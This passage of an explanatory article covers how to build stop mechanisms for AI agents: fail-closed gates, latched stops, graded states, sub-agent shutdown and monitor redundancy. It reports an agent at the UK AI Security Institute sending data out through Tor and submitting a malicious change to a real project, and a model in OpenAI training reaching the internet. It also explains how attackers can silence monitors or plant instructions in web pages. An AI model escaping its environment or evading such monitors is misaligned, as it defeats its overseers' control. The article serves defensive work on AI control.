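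Those two and a half hours are more than 250 times as long as Control Room's maximum delay. Control Room would have made almost no difference if staff had waited just as long before using it. If the alert had automatically triggered a termination order, the run would have ended about 13 minutes after the model reached the service, instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Control Room makes that possible, but somebody has to decide beforehand which alerts may stop a job without human approval.

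OpenAI already had a rule for such decisions, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Under this rule, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

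The rule rightly lets staff stop the model without first establishing that it is misbehaving, and it requires a pause if doubt remains. If the September alert had the highest priority, the rule called for a pause about two hours before the run ended.

But the rule fails open if nobody follows it. If the teams are still arguing after 30 minutes, or each thinks another team is handling the alert, the job continues. The monitoring system could fix this by starting a 30-minute countdown with each critical alert and sending the termination order at the end, unless a named person had marked the alert as false. People would still have time to investigate, but the job would no longer continue if they did nothing.

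After the September event, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Under the policy OpenAI published on 18 November, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Automating the response to this alert is sensible because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online and a false stop only delays the research.

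#### Detection takes time too

Once the decision is automated, detection takes the longest. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, detectors examine the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which check the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

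If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the job runs for an hour before Control Room receives an order, and the 35 seconds add only about 1% to that hour. Faster detection would therefore help much more than reducing the 35 seconds to zero, except where an alert already triggers the stop within a minute or so.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers. Before the August changes, the company concentrated its monitoring on the jobs it thought riskiest and did not monitor every training run that used tools. However quickly Control Room could stop a misbehaving job, one without a monitor can run until a person happens to notice it.

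### What OpenAI has not published

The 35-second maximum is the main performance figure available, and it is not enough to judge how well the mechanism works in practice. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often people have used Control Room to terminate jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. False stops affect safety as well as cost, because staff whose jobs often stop for no reason have an incentive to weaken the alerts or avoid the system.

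OpenAI also hasn't published results showing how Control Room behaves during a real outage. Useful results would include how long the servers take to start refusing requests and whether any keep accepting them.

The figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT or to other companies' use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says its systems for customers are already more centralized and that it can quickly take models offline there, but Diario TI found no specific times in the announcement.

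### Actions that continue after a refusal

A refusal doesn't undo or stop what a job has already sent to its tools. If a bug-fixing agent has started a program that copies a folder to another machine, the program keeps running without further model output, as the refund script does.

The restrictions around such a leftover program determine what it can do. In August, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model, and added network controls so that one compromised job can't reach the internet or other internal networks by itself. If those controls hold, the copying program can reach only the machines that the job was allowed to use. To stop it altogether, the operator has to send a separate order to the machine where it runs, either to end the program or to cut its connections.

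## Deciding what a stopped agent may still do

A programmer implementing "deny everything" has to decide what "everything" includes. If the refund shop's gate closes at 2:00 a.m., some refunds may already be on their way to a bank. Blocking the gate's own messages as well would prevent it from checking with the bank what happened to those refunds, but a rule that covers only refunds would let the agent go on emailing customers and reading their addresses.

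A workable definition of "stopped" is that once the gate has recorded a stop, it releases no further action of any kind that the agent requests. The gate itself may still write to its log, alert the operator and query other systems about actions it released earlier. Any other exception needs its own justification.

### Where an action can be when the stop arrives

Suppose a customer's card has expired, so the agent requests a $400 refund by bank transfer, which a manager has to approve. What a stop can do about the payment depends on how far it has got:

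| Where the payment is | What the gate can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet submitted to the gate | Refuse it on arrival | The agent's software keeps the request and submits it after the restart |
| Held at the gate for the manager | Cancel it | The manager approves it during the stop |
| Sent to the bank but unconfirmed | Record it as unknown, ask the bank about it and request a cancellation | The bank pays anyway |
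| Completed | Nothing | The customer keeps money that was not due |

The gate should cancel held payments instead of keeping them. The manager's decision is based on the agent's summary of the claim, and if hostile text in an email caused the stop, the summary may also be false. A payment held through the stop could go out the next morning on an approval nobody has rechecked.

The unconfirmed payment is the difficult case. If the gate sent it at 1:59:58 and closed at 2:00:00, the bank may never have received the request, may have queued it, or may have already paid, with the confirmation still in transit. These cases look the same from the gate. A cancellation request may work if the bank processes transfers in batches and the batch hasn't gone out, but an instant transfer is usually final within seconds. Restarting therefore includes matching unconfirmed payments against the bank's records.

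Once the bank has paid, the money can come back only through a new payment in the other direction. A person should decide whether to request one, because whatever misled the agent into paying could also mislead it about which payments to reverse.

The gate's log determines which group an action belongs to. Anything the gate released before it recorded the stop counts as sent, even if the agent's records differ. The gate should save the list of unconfirmed payments when it closes, because their total is the most the shop can still lose through that gate. If the list holds payments of $400, $40 and $25, that maximum is $465.

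### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders have had to define "stopped" for much longer. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, and each has a fairly close equivalent for an agent:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system removes power from the moving parts at once | The gate denies every action, and the operator revokes the agent's credentials and ends its processes |
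| 1 | The machine brakes under control, and then the power goes off | The agent's work reaches a safe point within a time limit, and then the same denial applies |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The agent pauses but keeps its credentials, its memory and its place in the task |

A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, isn't always the quickest way to stop a machine. A heavy grinding wheel can spin for minutes after the power goes off, but a powered motor can brake it in seconds. Similarly, an agent's queued work continues after its process has ended. Cancelling that work may require a connection to the queue, so the operator should empty the queue before cutting the connection.

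A category 1 stop needs a time limit on the braking. Motor drives often have a timer that removes the power after a set delay, even if the motor is still turning. An agent needs a similar timer, or it will keep running if it never reaches a safe point.

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and both cut the power. If the power stayed on, a fault in the controls could restart the machine while someone has a hand in it. A paused agent poses a similar risk because its key to the payment account still works, and the frameworks that Khan tested let actions through during a pause. Pausing is enough when a manager wants to read a claim, but not when the agent may be compromised.

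### When a sudden stop does harm

Suppose another of the shop's agents is moving 2 million order records from an old database table to a new one. It copies 10,000 records at a time, then deletes them from the old table. The gate closes halfway through, leaving a million orders in each table. The website reads only the old table, so half the customers see an empty order history.

Letting the agent finish would allow another ten minutes of deletions after somebody has tried to stop it. A better way is to make each batch a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. If a batch takes six seconds, the gate can let the current one finish, or cut it off and have the database undo it. Either way, no record is lost or duplicated, but the website is still missing half the orders.

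Changing the order of the work also removes that problem. If the agent copies everything first, and deletes the old records only after a person has checked the copy and switched the website over, a stop during the copying leaves the website working normally. Builders should look for such a redesign before they add an exception to the stop. Some jobs can't be redesigned this way; several widely used databases, for example, can't undo a change to a table's structure as part of a transaction.

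When a stopped agent is denied every action, the equipment it controls stays as the agent last set it. In a cold store, the agent might have switched off the compressor for an hour to save electricity. If the agent is stopped during that hour, nothing will switch the compressor back on, and the stock will spoil.

### Handing control to something simpler

Control engineers would give the cold store a second controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, Simplex, which engineers first proposed for testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller does the work but has no safety guarantee. A simple, safe controller typically uses conventional methods to halt the system or keep it within safe limits. A monitor selects which controller is in charge.

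*S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its uses. Nobody has to prove that the complex controller is safe, as long as the safe controller and the part that chooses between them are correct. The well-known Auto GCAS system, for example, keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs a single preset manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

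In the cold store, the AI agent would be the high-performance controller, running the compressor when electricity is cheap, and an ordinary thermostat would be the safe one. The monitor has to switch early enough for the thermostat to succeed:

switching temperature = highest safe temperature − (fastest warming rate × time until cooling takes effect)

If the stock must stay below 5°C, the room warms by at most 0.1°C a minute, and the compressor needs ten minutes to take effect, the monitor must switch at 4°C or below. It should also check the agent's proposed actions, because a command to switch the compressor off for six hours is unsafe even if the room is at 2°C when the agent gives it. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) monitors both the system's state and the complex controller's proposed actions.

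*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds a condition that suits a dead man's switch. The complex controller stays in control only while the assumptions behind its safe operation hold. If one assumption is that somebody is monitoring the agent, a stale heartbeat justifies handing control to the thermostat, however cold the room is.

A thermostat program on the agent's own computer would have little protection against an agent that can run code there. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that puts the safe controller and the decision module on a separate chip, and applies it to a complex controller infected with malware. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* has the decision module switch back to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. That is reasonable after a brief disturbance, but if the thermostat took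 over because the agent was misbehaving, the handover should be latched, since a room at 3°C shows only that the thermostat works.

Simplex depends on having a simple controller that is good enough. No simple program can judge refund claims, so the shop's version would do less. When the gate closes, a small program could send each customer a fixed message saying staff will answer in the morning, and add the claim to a list.

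#### What a drone does when the link fails

Drones have the same problem, because a drone that loses its radio link can't just stop in the air, so the pilot sets a lost-link procedure before take-off. In a common one, the drone hovers for a few seconds in case the link returns, climbs high enough to clear nearby obstacles, flies back to the take-off point and lands. Other settings make the drone land where it is or, if it is about to leave its permitted area, shut off its motors.

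A drone's lost-link procedure is stored on board, so it works without the link. It is also fixed, so people on the ground and air traffic controllers can know in advance where the drone will go. But a preset return height of 30 metres will fly the drone into a 50-metre building in its path, so the pilot has to review the settings for each site. An agent's closing procedure needs the same review whenever its tools change, because a step that was harmless when the agent could only draft emails may do harm once it can send them.

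### A short list of closing actions

These cases support letting a few fixed actions through after a stop. Otherwise, a stop can leave order records locked, files half written and customers waiting for replies they will never get. Operators who expect these problems will also hesitate to stop the agent.

Every exception to a stop gives unwanted actions a way to continue. Letting an agent "finish the current task" is dangerous if an attacker chose the task. If it may "tell the customer", a compromised agent can put other people's addresses into an email. Even "undo recent changes" can destroy the evidence of what the agent did. Lists of exceptions also tend to grow, as each team adds a step it can't do without.

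The objection rules out any closing action whose content the model chooses. It is much weaker against an action with fixed content that a separate program carries out. An attacker can do very little with a program that unlocks an order record or sends a prewritten message. This approach also allows fewer actions. If the fleet of 200 agents had ten seconds to finish up, the agents could take 1,000 more actions of their own choosing. If the gate instead sends one prewritten message for each agent, it sends 200 messages, all of which the operator has read in advance.

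The shop's list could be this short:

- **Unlock the order record** that the agent was working on.
- **Send the prewritten message** to the customer, once, at the address in the order.
- **Save the agent's memory and recent requests** where the agent can't alter them.

The gate or a small program beside it carries out the actions on this list within ten seconds, after which they are no longer allowed. The operator also needs a way to skip the list, since a message to customers may be the wrong thing to send during a fraud.

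### Agents that start other agents

So far the stop has concerned a single agent, but many agents can start others. The refund agent might start one sub-agent to examine the photo of the kettle and another to translate the complaint, and the translator might start a third to look up a technical term. If the operator ends only the first agent, the rest may keep going. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, treat these orphaned agents as a failure of authorization. They recommend three controls:

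1. **Recursive shutdown.** An agent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to shut down as well.
2. **Limited lifetimes.** Each agent shuts down automatically after a set time, so an orphan can't run forever.
3. **Caps.** The platform limits how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call other services and how many resources they can use.

Recursive shutdown, like any stop order, relies on the agent to carry it out. If the refund agent has crashed, it can't signal its sub-agents, and if it is compromised, it may not. The gate should therefore keep its own record of which agent started which, and deny requests from the refund agent and all its descendants when the operator stops it. It should block new sub-agents first, because a parent that is still running may replace each one that disappears.

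A limited lifetime stops sub-agents that the stop signal misses, but only if each sub-agent's end time is no later than its parent's. If every new agent gets a fresh five minutes instead, an orphaned sub-agent can start a successor in its last second, the successor can do the same, and the chain can go on indefinitely.

The cap limits how many actions orphaned sub-agents can take before their lifetime ends. If there are at most ten, each acting every two seconds, they can take no more than 1,500 actions in five minutes. A lifetime without a cap would not limit the total. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each agent instance its own identity, since otherwise an operator can't tell identical sub-agents apart in the log.

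They also point out that changing or revoking permissions in the middle of a task has to interrupt the agents already at work. A system that checks permissions only when a task starts would let the translator finish a job that began a second before the stop, however long the job takes.

### Cutting the network and the link to the model

A full stop also has to close the routes that bypass the gate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026. The NCSC advises operators to ensure they can always "pull the plug" at once. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that operators may need controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agents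 off from the model infrastructure.

An operator may need to cut off an agent's access to both the model and the network. Scripts that are already running don't need the model, and an agent whose model runs on the same machine can keep making decisions and changing local files without the network. The NCSC recommends keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model service separate where possible, which lets an operator cut off access to the model or the network without shutting down everything else.

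*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the four levels of network restriction in the NCSC's advice. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, at level 3 only the model's own service, and at level 4 nothing outside its sealed environment, where the model also runs. The NCSC presents the levels as a way to set up an agent, but they are equally useful for stopping one in stages. An operator could move an agent from level 2 to level 3 within seconds if somebody had already prepared the network rule.

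An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why the wider cuts matter. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, disabled internal access and stopped all related evaluations, including those in which nobody had yet found a problem. These steps could not withdraw the proposed change, which the agent had already submitted on another organisation's website.

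### Graded states

A gate can have several stopped states, since a dead monitor and a hijacked agent call for different responses. Reid and colleagues recommend giving the people who review agents the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back staged actions or force manual operation. Otherwise, reviewers can approve actions but can't really intervene.

Designers are most likely to misjudge the "read-only" state. Heaton explains that an agent can leak data without permission to change anything if it can see private information, read outside content and make outgoing connections. A hostile web page can contain instructions to put the private data into the next web address the agent visits. Fetching a page can also trigger a confirmation or a password reset on the site that receives the request. A read-only agent should therefore read only the operator's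 own systems, through the gate, with no other connections.

More states mean more rules that can be wrong, and a gate that must identify the fault before it closes will sometimes misidentify it. The gate should therefore move automatically only to a stricter state, and go straight to the strictest if it can't determine which trigger applies. A person must authorize any move to a less strict state. In the state the table calls "fully denied", the gate can still write to its log, send alerts and query the bank.

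| State | Trigger | What the agent may do | What leads to full denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish current work | Planned maintenance, with the monitor working and nothing suspicious | Complete the step under way, but start nothing new | Ten seconds pass and the step is still running |
| Read-only | The monitor's heartbeat is stale, but nothing suggests that the agent is at fault | Look up orders and draft replies for staff to send | The agent requests anything else |
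| Isolated | Signs of compromise that staff need to investigate | Run inside its sealed environment, with no outside connection except a one-way feed to the log | Any connection gets out, or the investigation ends |
| Fully denied | Confirmed compromise, an emergency order or an unknown trigger | Nothing, because the operator has revoked its credentials, ended its processes and cut off its model | Already in force |

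## Weighing the cost of stopping when nothing is wrong

When a gate can automatically move only to a stricter state, any fault in the stop mechanism pushes it towards stopping. Suppose a wholesaler runs 200 agents behind gates that depend on one monitor. If a bad software update crashes the monitor, all 200 agents are idle within 25 seconds, even though nothing is wrong with them. A corrupt rule file in the policy service can have the same effect.

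An attacker can cause a false stop on purpose without breaking into anything. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a timeout of 25 seconds, flooding the monitor's network connection for 20 seconds is enough to trigger one. Signatures and one-time challenges don't prevent this. A blackmailer could do it on the busiest day of the year and repeat it after every restart.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

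Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies, whose programs use them by sending requests. A component called Service Control makes checks on each request, including whether the customer is within its quota (the limit on how much it may use). A large part of Google's business depends on requests passing these checks.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose checkout was failing during the outage, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control. It released the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

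On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody made a change that contained blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control's new code couldn't handle a blank field, so the service crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same field and crashed again.

Engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had its own off switch, which they had ready after about 25 minutes and had applied everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Google should have made each copy wait a random, increasing time between attempts, but hadn't. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

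Google (2025) put the incident at three hours in a preliminary report. The last product to recover, a service that runs AI models for customers, took almost seven and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). The outage affected Gmail, Google Calendar and the service that gives other companies' programs access to Google's Gemini models. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of outage reports for Google Cloud, Spotify and Discord. Google's first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had taken down its status page. Some customers couldn't see what was happening because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud.

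Requests failed because Service Control, the Google program that had to approve them, kept crashing. Nobody at Google seems to have decided that requests should fail whenever Service Control did. Afterwards, Google decided to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve a request when one of the checks breaks.

### Why others fail closed

Google's choice to fail open makes sense for quotas. A request that skips the quota check is nearly always ordinary, and at worst a customer exceeds its quota, whereas refusing every request stopped work at many businesses. But Service Control also checks whether requests are authorized, and failing open there could let strangers read other people's files. Separating the checks would let Google treat the two differently, though its report doesn't specify which will fail open.

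Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, went through a similar change of mind. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch to turn off some test rules. The software skipped the rules correctly, but a bug made it fail when it then looked for their results and found none. According to Cloudflare (2025), the bug had existed for years, and the failure affected customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. The company promised to replace such hard failures with fail-open behaviour. *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's account of the finished work, describes a more careful rule. The software first falls back on the last configuration that worked. If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers have chosen for that case. The bot detector fails open, because letting some unwanted bots through is better than taking a website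 offline.

PolicyLayer's *What is Fail-Closed?* argues that, for agents, wrongly denying an action is almost always less harmful than wrongly allowing one. A person has to step in after a wrong denial, but the damage from a wrongly allowed action may be permanent. PolicyLayer sells a gate that fails closed, so "almost always" deserves some suspicion. The reasoning is sound for payments and deletions but much weaker for an agent that looks up delivery dates. Roughly the same reasoning explains why OpenAI can accept that a fault in Control Room halts its research.

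Some systems fail open only when every check fails. AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* describes software that spreads requests across several servers and avoids any that fail a health check. If they all fail, it sends requests to all of them. This is reasonable because a broken health check is often more likely than the simultaneous failure of every server. A gate that protects money shouldn't fail open this way, because an attacker who can silence one monitor may be able to silence them all.

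### A rule for each class of action

The choice depends on what an unchecked action can do, so the operator should make it separately for each class of action. The gate should fail closed when

chance of harm without supervision × cost of that harm > cost of denial

All three figures cover the same period. Suppose the wholesaler's agents pay suppliers and also search order records, and the gate loses the monitor's heartbeat for ten minutes. With invented figures, the rule gives opposite answers for the two:

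| | Supplier payments | Read-only search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm in ten minutes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of that harm | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Expected harm | $5,000 | $50 |
| Cost of denial for ten minutes | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| What the gate should do | Deny | Allow |

The $50,000 figure is for a leak of customer records and would be far too low if the search tool could also send data outside the company. Each tool's entry in the gate's rules therefore needs a setting for what happens on silence, with denial as the default.

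The harm from blocking payments rises unevenly with time. Suppliers won't notice a payment that is ten minutes late, but after three days they may stop delivering. Allowing payments can therefore become the better choice as an outage goes on. Even then, the gate shouldn't reopen automatically, because an attacker could keep blocking heartbeats until it did.

### When the probabilities are guesses

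The weak part of the rule is the 0.1%. Serious harm from agents is too rare at any one company to estimate its rate, and the models change before anyone can collect enough history. Test results don't provide that rate either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check on the commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, but Anthropic warns against reading that as the miss rate in real use, because the testers built the attacks to find the check's weak points.

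If a gate fails open, an attacker has every reason to cut the heartbeat before attacking, so harm may be much more likely during a silence than in an ordinary ten minutes. The rule should therefore use the chance of harm given that the heartbeat has stopped. If one silence in 100 is deliberate and half of those attacks succeed, that chance is at least 0.5%. At 0.5%, expected harm is $25,000 for payments and $250 for search. The decisions stay the same here, but other figures might change them.

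An operator can avoid estimating the chance directly by working out where the decision would change:

break-even chance = cost of denial ÷ cost of harm

The break-even chance for payments is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Nobody can tell a 0.04% chance from a 0.1% chance, so the calculation in the table is a weak reason to deny payments. For search the break-even chance is 4%, or one in 25, and an operator can often be fairly confident that the real chance is lower.

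When the estimate is too close to break-even to decide, the operator should consider which mistake is reversible. The wholesaler can make a late payment an hour later, but it may never recover $5 million. A 0.1% chance of losing $5 million also has the same expected cost as a $5,000 bill, but a company that the larger loss would bankrupt should deny the payments even if the calculation slightly favors allowing them.

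Another way is to limit the loss enough that the probability of an attack doesn't matter. If the gate allows at most $2,000 in total payments during a silence, the money at risk can't exceed the cost of denial. This works only if $2,000 covers the payments that can't wait.

Denying refunds is still the better choice for the refund shop unless the chance of an attack is below one in 1,500. At one refund of up to $100 every two seconds, a compromised agent could pay out $30,000 in ten minutes, while denying refunds for ten minutes at night might cost $20 in goodwill.

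### Making false stops rarer and smaller

If the gate has to fail closed, the operator can still reduce how often it does so when nothing is wrong and how many agents each stop affects, though every way of doing this has drawbacks.

The simplest option is a second signal path. If two independent network routes are each down 1% of the time, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* describes how Microsoft runs its backup sign-in service on separate cloud and network routes for this reason. A second route costs money, has to be secured, and doesn't protect against a fault in the monitor itself. Google had a copy of Service Control in every region, but all the copies ran the same code and read the same data, so they crashed together.

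#### Two-out-of-three voting

Chemical plants and power stations often use three sensors and act when any two agree. A gate can do the same with three monitors, closing when at least two are silent. Suppose each monitor is wrongly silent 1% of the time and misses 10% of frauds, and that a monitor withholds its heartbeat when it detects one. If the monitors fail independently, the arrangements compare like this:

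| Monitors | The gate closes when | Time wrongly closed | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It is silent | 1% | 10% |
| Two | Either is silent | 2% | 1% |
| Two | Both are silent | 0.01% | 19% |
| Three | At least two are silent | 0.03% | 2.8% |

An operator with two monitors has to choose between more false stops and more missed frauds, but using three reduces both. With three, an attacker also has to block two monitors to stop the fleet, or take over two to keep the gate open.

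These gains depend on the monitors failing independently. Three copies of one program share its bugs, and three copies of one AI model will probably be fooled by the same fraudulent email. The monitors should therefore work in different ways, for example with one using fixed rules and another using a model, which means building and maintaining three programs. The gate should count the votes itself, since a separate vote counter would be another part whose failure stops everything.

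Voting also lets two monitors outvote the only one that has detected a fraud. The gate could avoid this by obeying an explicit stop order from any single monitor, since an order means that the monitor has found something. It could still wait for two monitors to go silent before stopping the agent, because silence is often just a network fault.

#### A grace period with fewer rights

During an outage of its main sign-in service, Microsoft lets people who are already signed in continue and refuses new sessions. Renewals of existing sessions make up more than 90% of all sign-ins, so most users notice nothing. According to Microsoft's *Resilience defaults*, the backup service can't look up a user's current role, so by default it relies on data from the start of the session, and somebody who has since lost a role may keep the access that came with it. It also extends sessions that should have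 required a new sign-in every hour, though revocations still work. An administrator can turn the default off for a sensitive policy, but if that policy applies to a group, the service then blocks people outside the group too, because it can't check who belongs.

An agent's grace period could be a few minutes in the read-only state before full denial. An attacker gets those minutes too. If a single heartbeat starts a new grace period, an attacker can let one heartbeat through every few minutes and keep the agent running almost unwatched, so the gate should limit the total grace time per day.

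The period without a check should be short even if nothing bad happens at first, because running without a check is safest just after it fails, while little else has changed. Pingoru also reproduces Google's report on a network fault of 18 July 2025, in which a control device lost its connection and the network failed open. This had done no harm at 7:39 a.m., but at 7:50 the network's layout changed, traffic took poor routes without the device to direct it, and customers began losing data packets.

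#### Separate stop zones

The wholesaler could divide its 200 agents into ten zones of 20, each with its own monitor and copy of the rules. A monitor crash would then idle only 20 agents. Crashes would happen about ten times as often, so the total idle time would stay the same, but the company would rarely lose every agent at once.

Cloudflare runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and sends each change to its free customers first. This separation has to cover data as well as software. Google released its code one region at a time but still had an outage, because a policy change reached every region in seconds.

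Zones make urgent changes slower. A rule that blocks a stolen card should reach all ten zones quickly, but a faulty rule sent by the same fast route would spread just as quickly. And when one zone's monitor detects an attack, the other nine keep working, so the operator needs a stop order that reaches them all.

#### Checks that can safely fail open

Some checks in a chain can fail open. In Kubernetes, operators can add programs that modify requests and others that accept or reject the result. By default, even a request that complies with every rule fails if one of these programs is down. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting the modifying programs fail open and checking the final result separately. In the refund shop, a program that labels each refund with a risk score could also fail open if the gate treats a refund without a label as high-risk. The final check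 then has to cover everything the earlier one might have left undone.

The tools for repairing a fail-closed watchdog shouldn't depend on the watchdog itself. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so a wide outage could lock out the people who had to fix it. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Each backup also bypasses the normal checks, so it needs close guarding.

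### When staff bypass the stop

False stops do more lasting damage if they persuade people to disable the mechanism. A fleet of 200 with a short timeout would have 1.7 false stops a day, so staff would clear about 620 stops a year, perhaps including one caused by a real attack. They would be unlikely to investigate each one carefully.

Factories have decades of experience with unnecessary stops. Many machines have interlocks, switches that stop the machine when somebody opens a guard, and workers often tape them down or fit a spare key. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. On average, the respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% permanently. These are estimates from people who chose to answer, so the exact figures mean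 little, but the practice is clearly common.

Workers mostly defeat safeguards that get in the way of a job. In the German survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the tasks that most often led to this, and about half named setting up and repairs. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, also found that workers commonly defeated safeguards when setting up, as well as when clearing away metal shavings. In the German survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that workers defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, against 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work.

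Where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that it had been done on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and accidents from it were twice as common. Company size may explain part of the difference, since small firms tended to be more tolerant and to have more defeated safeguards.

People treat AI agents' safeguards much the same way. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its automatic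 check, and testers working on somebody else's code may have been less careful than they would be with their own. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

A person is a poor substitute for a broken monitor. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a new Claude Code session starts with manual approval if the automatic check isn't available. This is safer than no check, but an operator who copies it should request approval only for a few consequential actions.

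Bypassing the payment gate can easily cost more than the false stops it avoids. Suppose the wholesaler's staff get tired of interruptions and switch the gate off for a day. At $5,000 of expected harm per ten minutes, the day's total is $720,000. It would take 360 false stops of ten minutes each to lose that much by denying payments.

False alarms should do less harm if each one stops less work. The security company Check Point warns that users get around safeguards that interrupt work too readily, according to the Finnish trade site ETN. Check Point proposes blocking only the dangerous action and offering the agent a safe way to continue. In the company's own research tests, this prevented about as many attacks as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no safeguard. Check Point hasn't shown the same for a commercial product, and the method doesn't help when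 the monitor has stopped working and nobody can judge which action is dangerous.

Operators can also remove the reasons for bypassing. DGUV points out that workers have an incentive to defeat a safeguard if the manufacturer provides no safe mode for troubleshooting. A developer who needs to debug the refund agent should have a test mode connected to a simulated payment company, so that nobody has to disable the real gate. If staff sometimes need an override, a named person should open one zone for 30 minutes, everyone on duty should be able to see that it is open, and the gate should close automatically when the time is up.

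## Restarting safely after a stop

Suppose the refund shop's monitor crashes at 2:00 a.m. and its heartbeats resume at 2:04. The gate can reopen immediately or stay closed until a person opens it. The new heartbeats don't show why the monitor stopped. It could have run out of memory, or an attacker could have changed its rules.

### Automatic return and latched stops

The Agent Status Protocol uses automatic return, so any message from an agent clears its "unreachable" status. Gosmar and colleagues also let an agent save its reports during a short outage and send them in one batch, so the first to arrive may be several minutes old. An old report does little harm on a dashboard, because later reports soon correct it. If a person had to approve every return, the dashboard would list working agents as unreachable while they waited for approval.

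ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires the stop to latch, meaning that it stays in force until a person resets the button by hand. The reset only permits a restart, and someone must then start the machine as a separate action. Otherwise, a worker who released the button could set a press moving while a colleague was still clearing a jam. Under IEC 60204-1, which defines the stop categories, nobody can restart the machine until every emergency stop has been reset.

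A gate needs the same rule, because the monitor and a manager may each have ordered a stop for a different reason. It should store each stop separately, so that clearing one leaves the other in place, and on disk, so that both survive a restart of the gate.

Automatic return suits a status display, but a latched stop, which holds until a person clears it, is the safer default for anything that authorizes action. Latching after every brief silence is expensive, though. Nobody arrives at the shop until 8:00, so a latched stop at 2:00 would block refunds for six hours. If every ten minutes of blocked refunds costs $20 in goodwill, the stop costs about $700, while a compromised agent could pay out $30,000 in ten minutes. Automatic return is therefore cheaper if fewer than about one in 40 such silences hides an attack that the restarted monitor then misses for ten minutes.

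The shop can't measure that rate, but it can let the gate reopen automatically only when an attack is least likely. The gate might reopen by itself only if the monitor was silent for less than ten minutes, nobody has ordered a stop, the monitor's software and rules are unchanged, and the monitor has checked every refund that went out since its last completed check. A second silence on the same night would latch the gate closed until a person reopened it.

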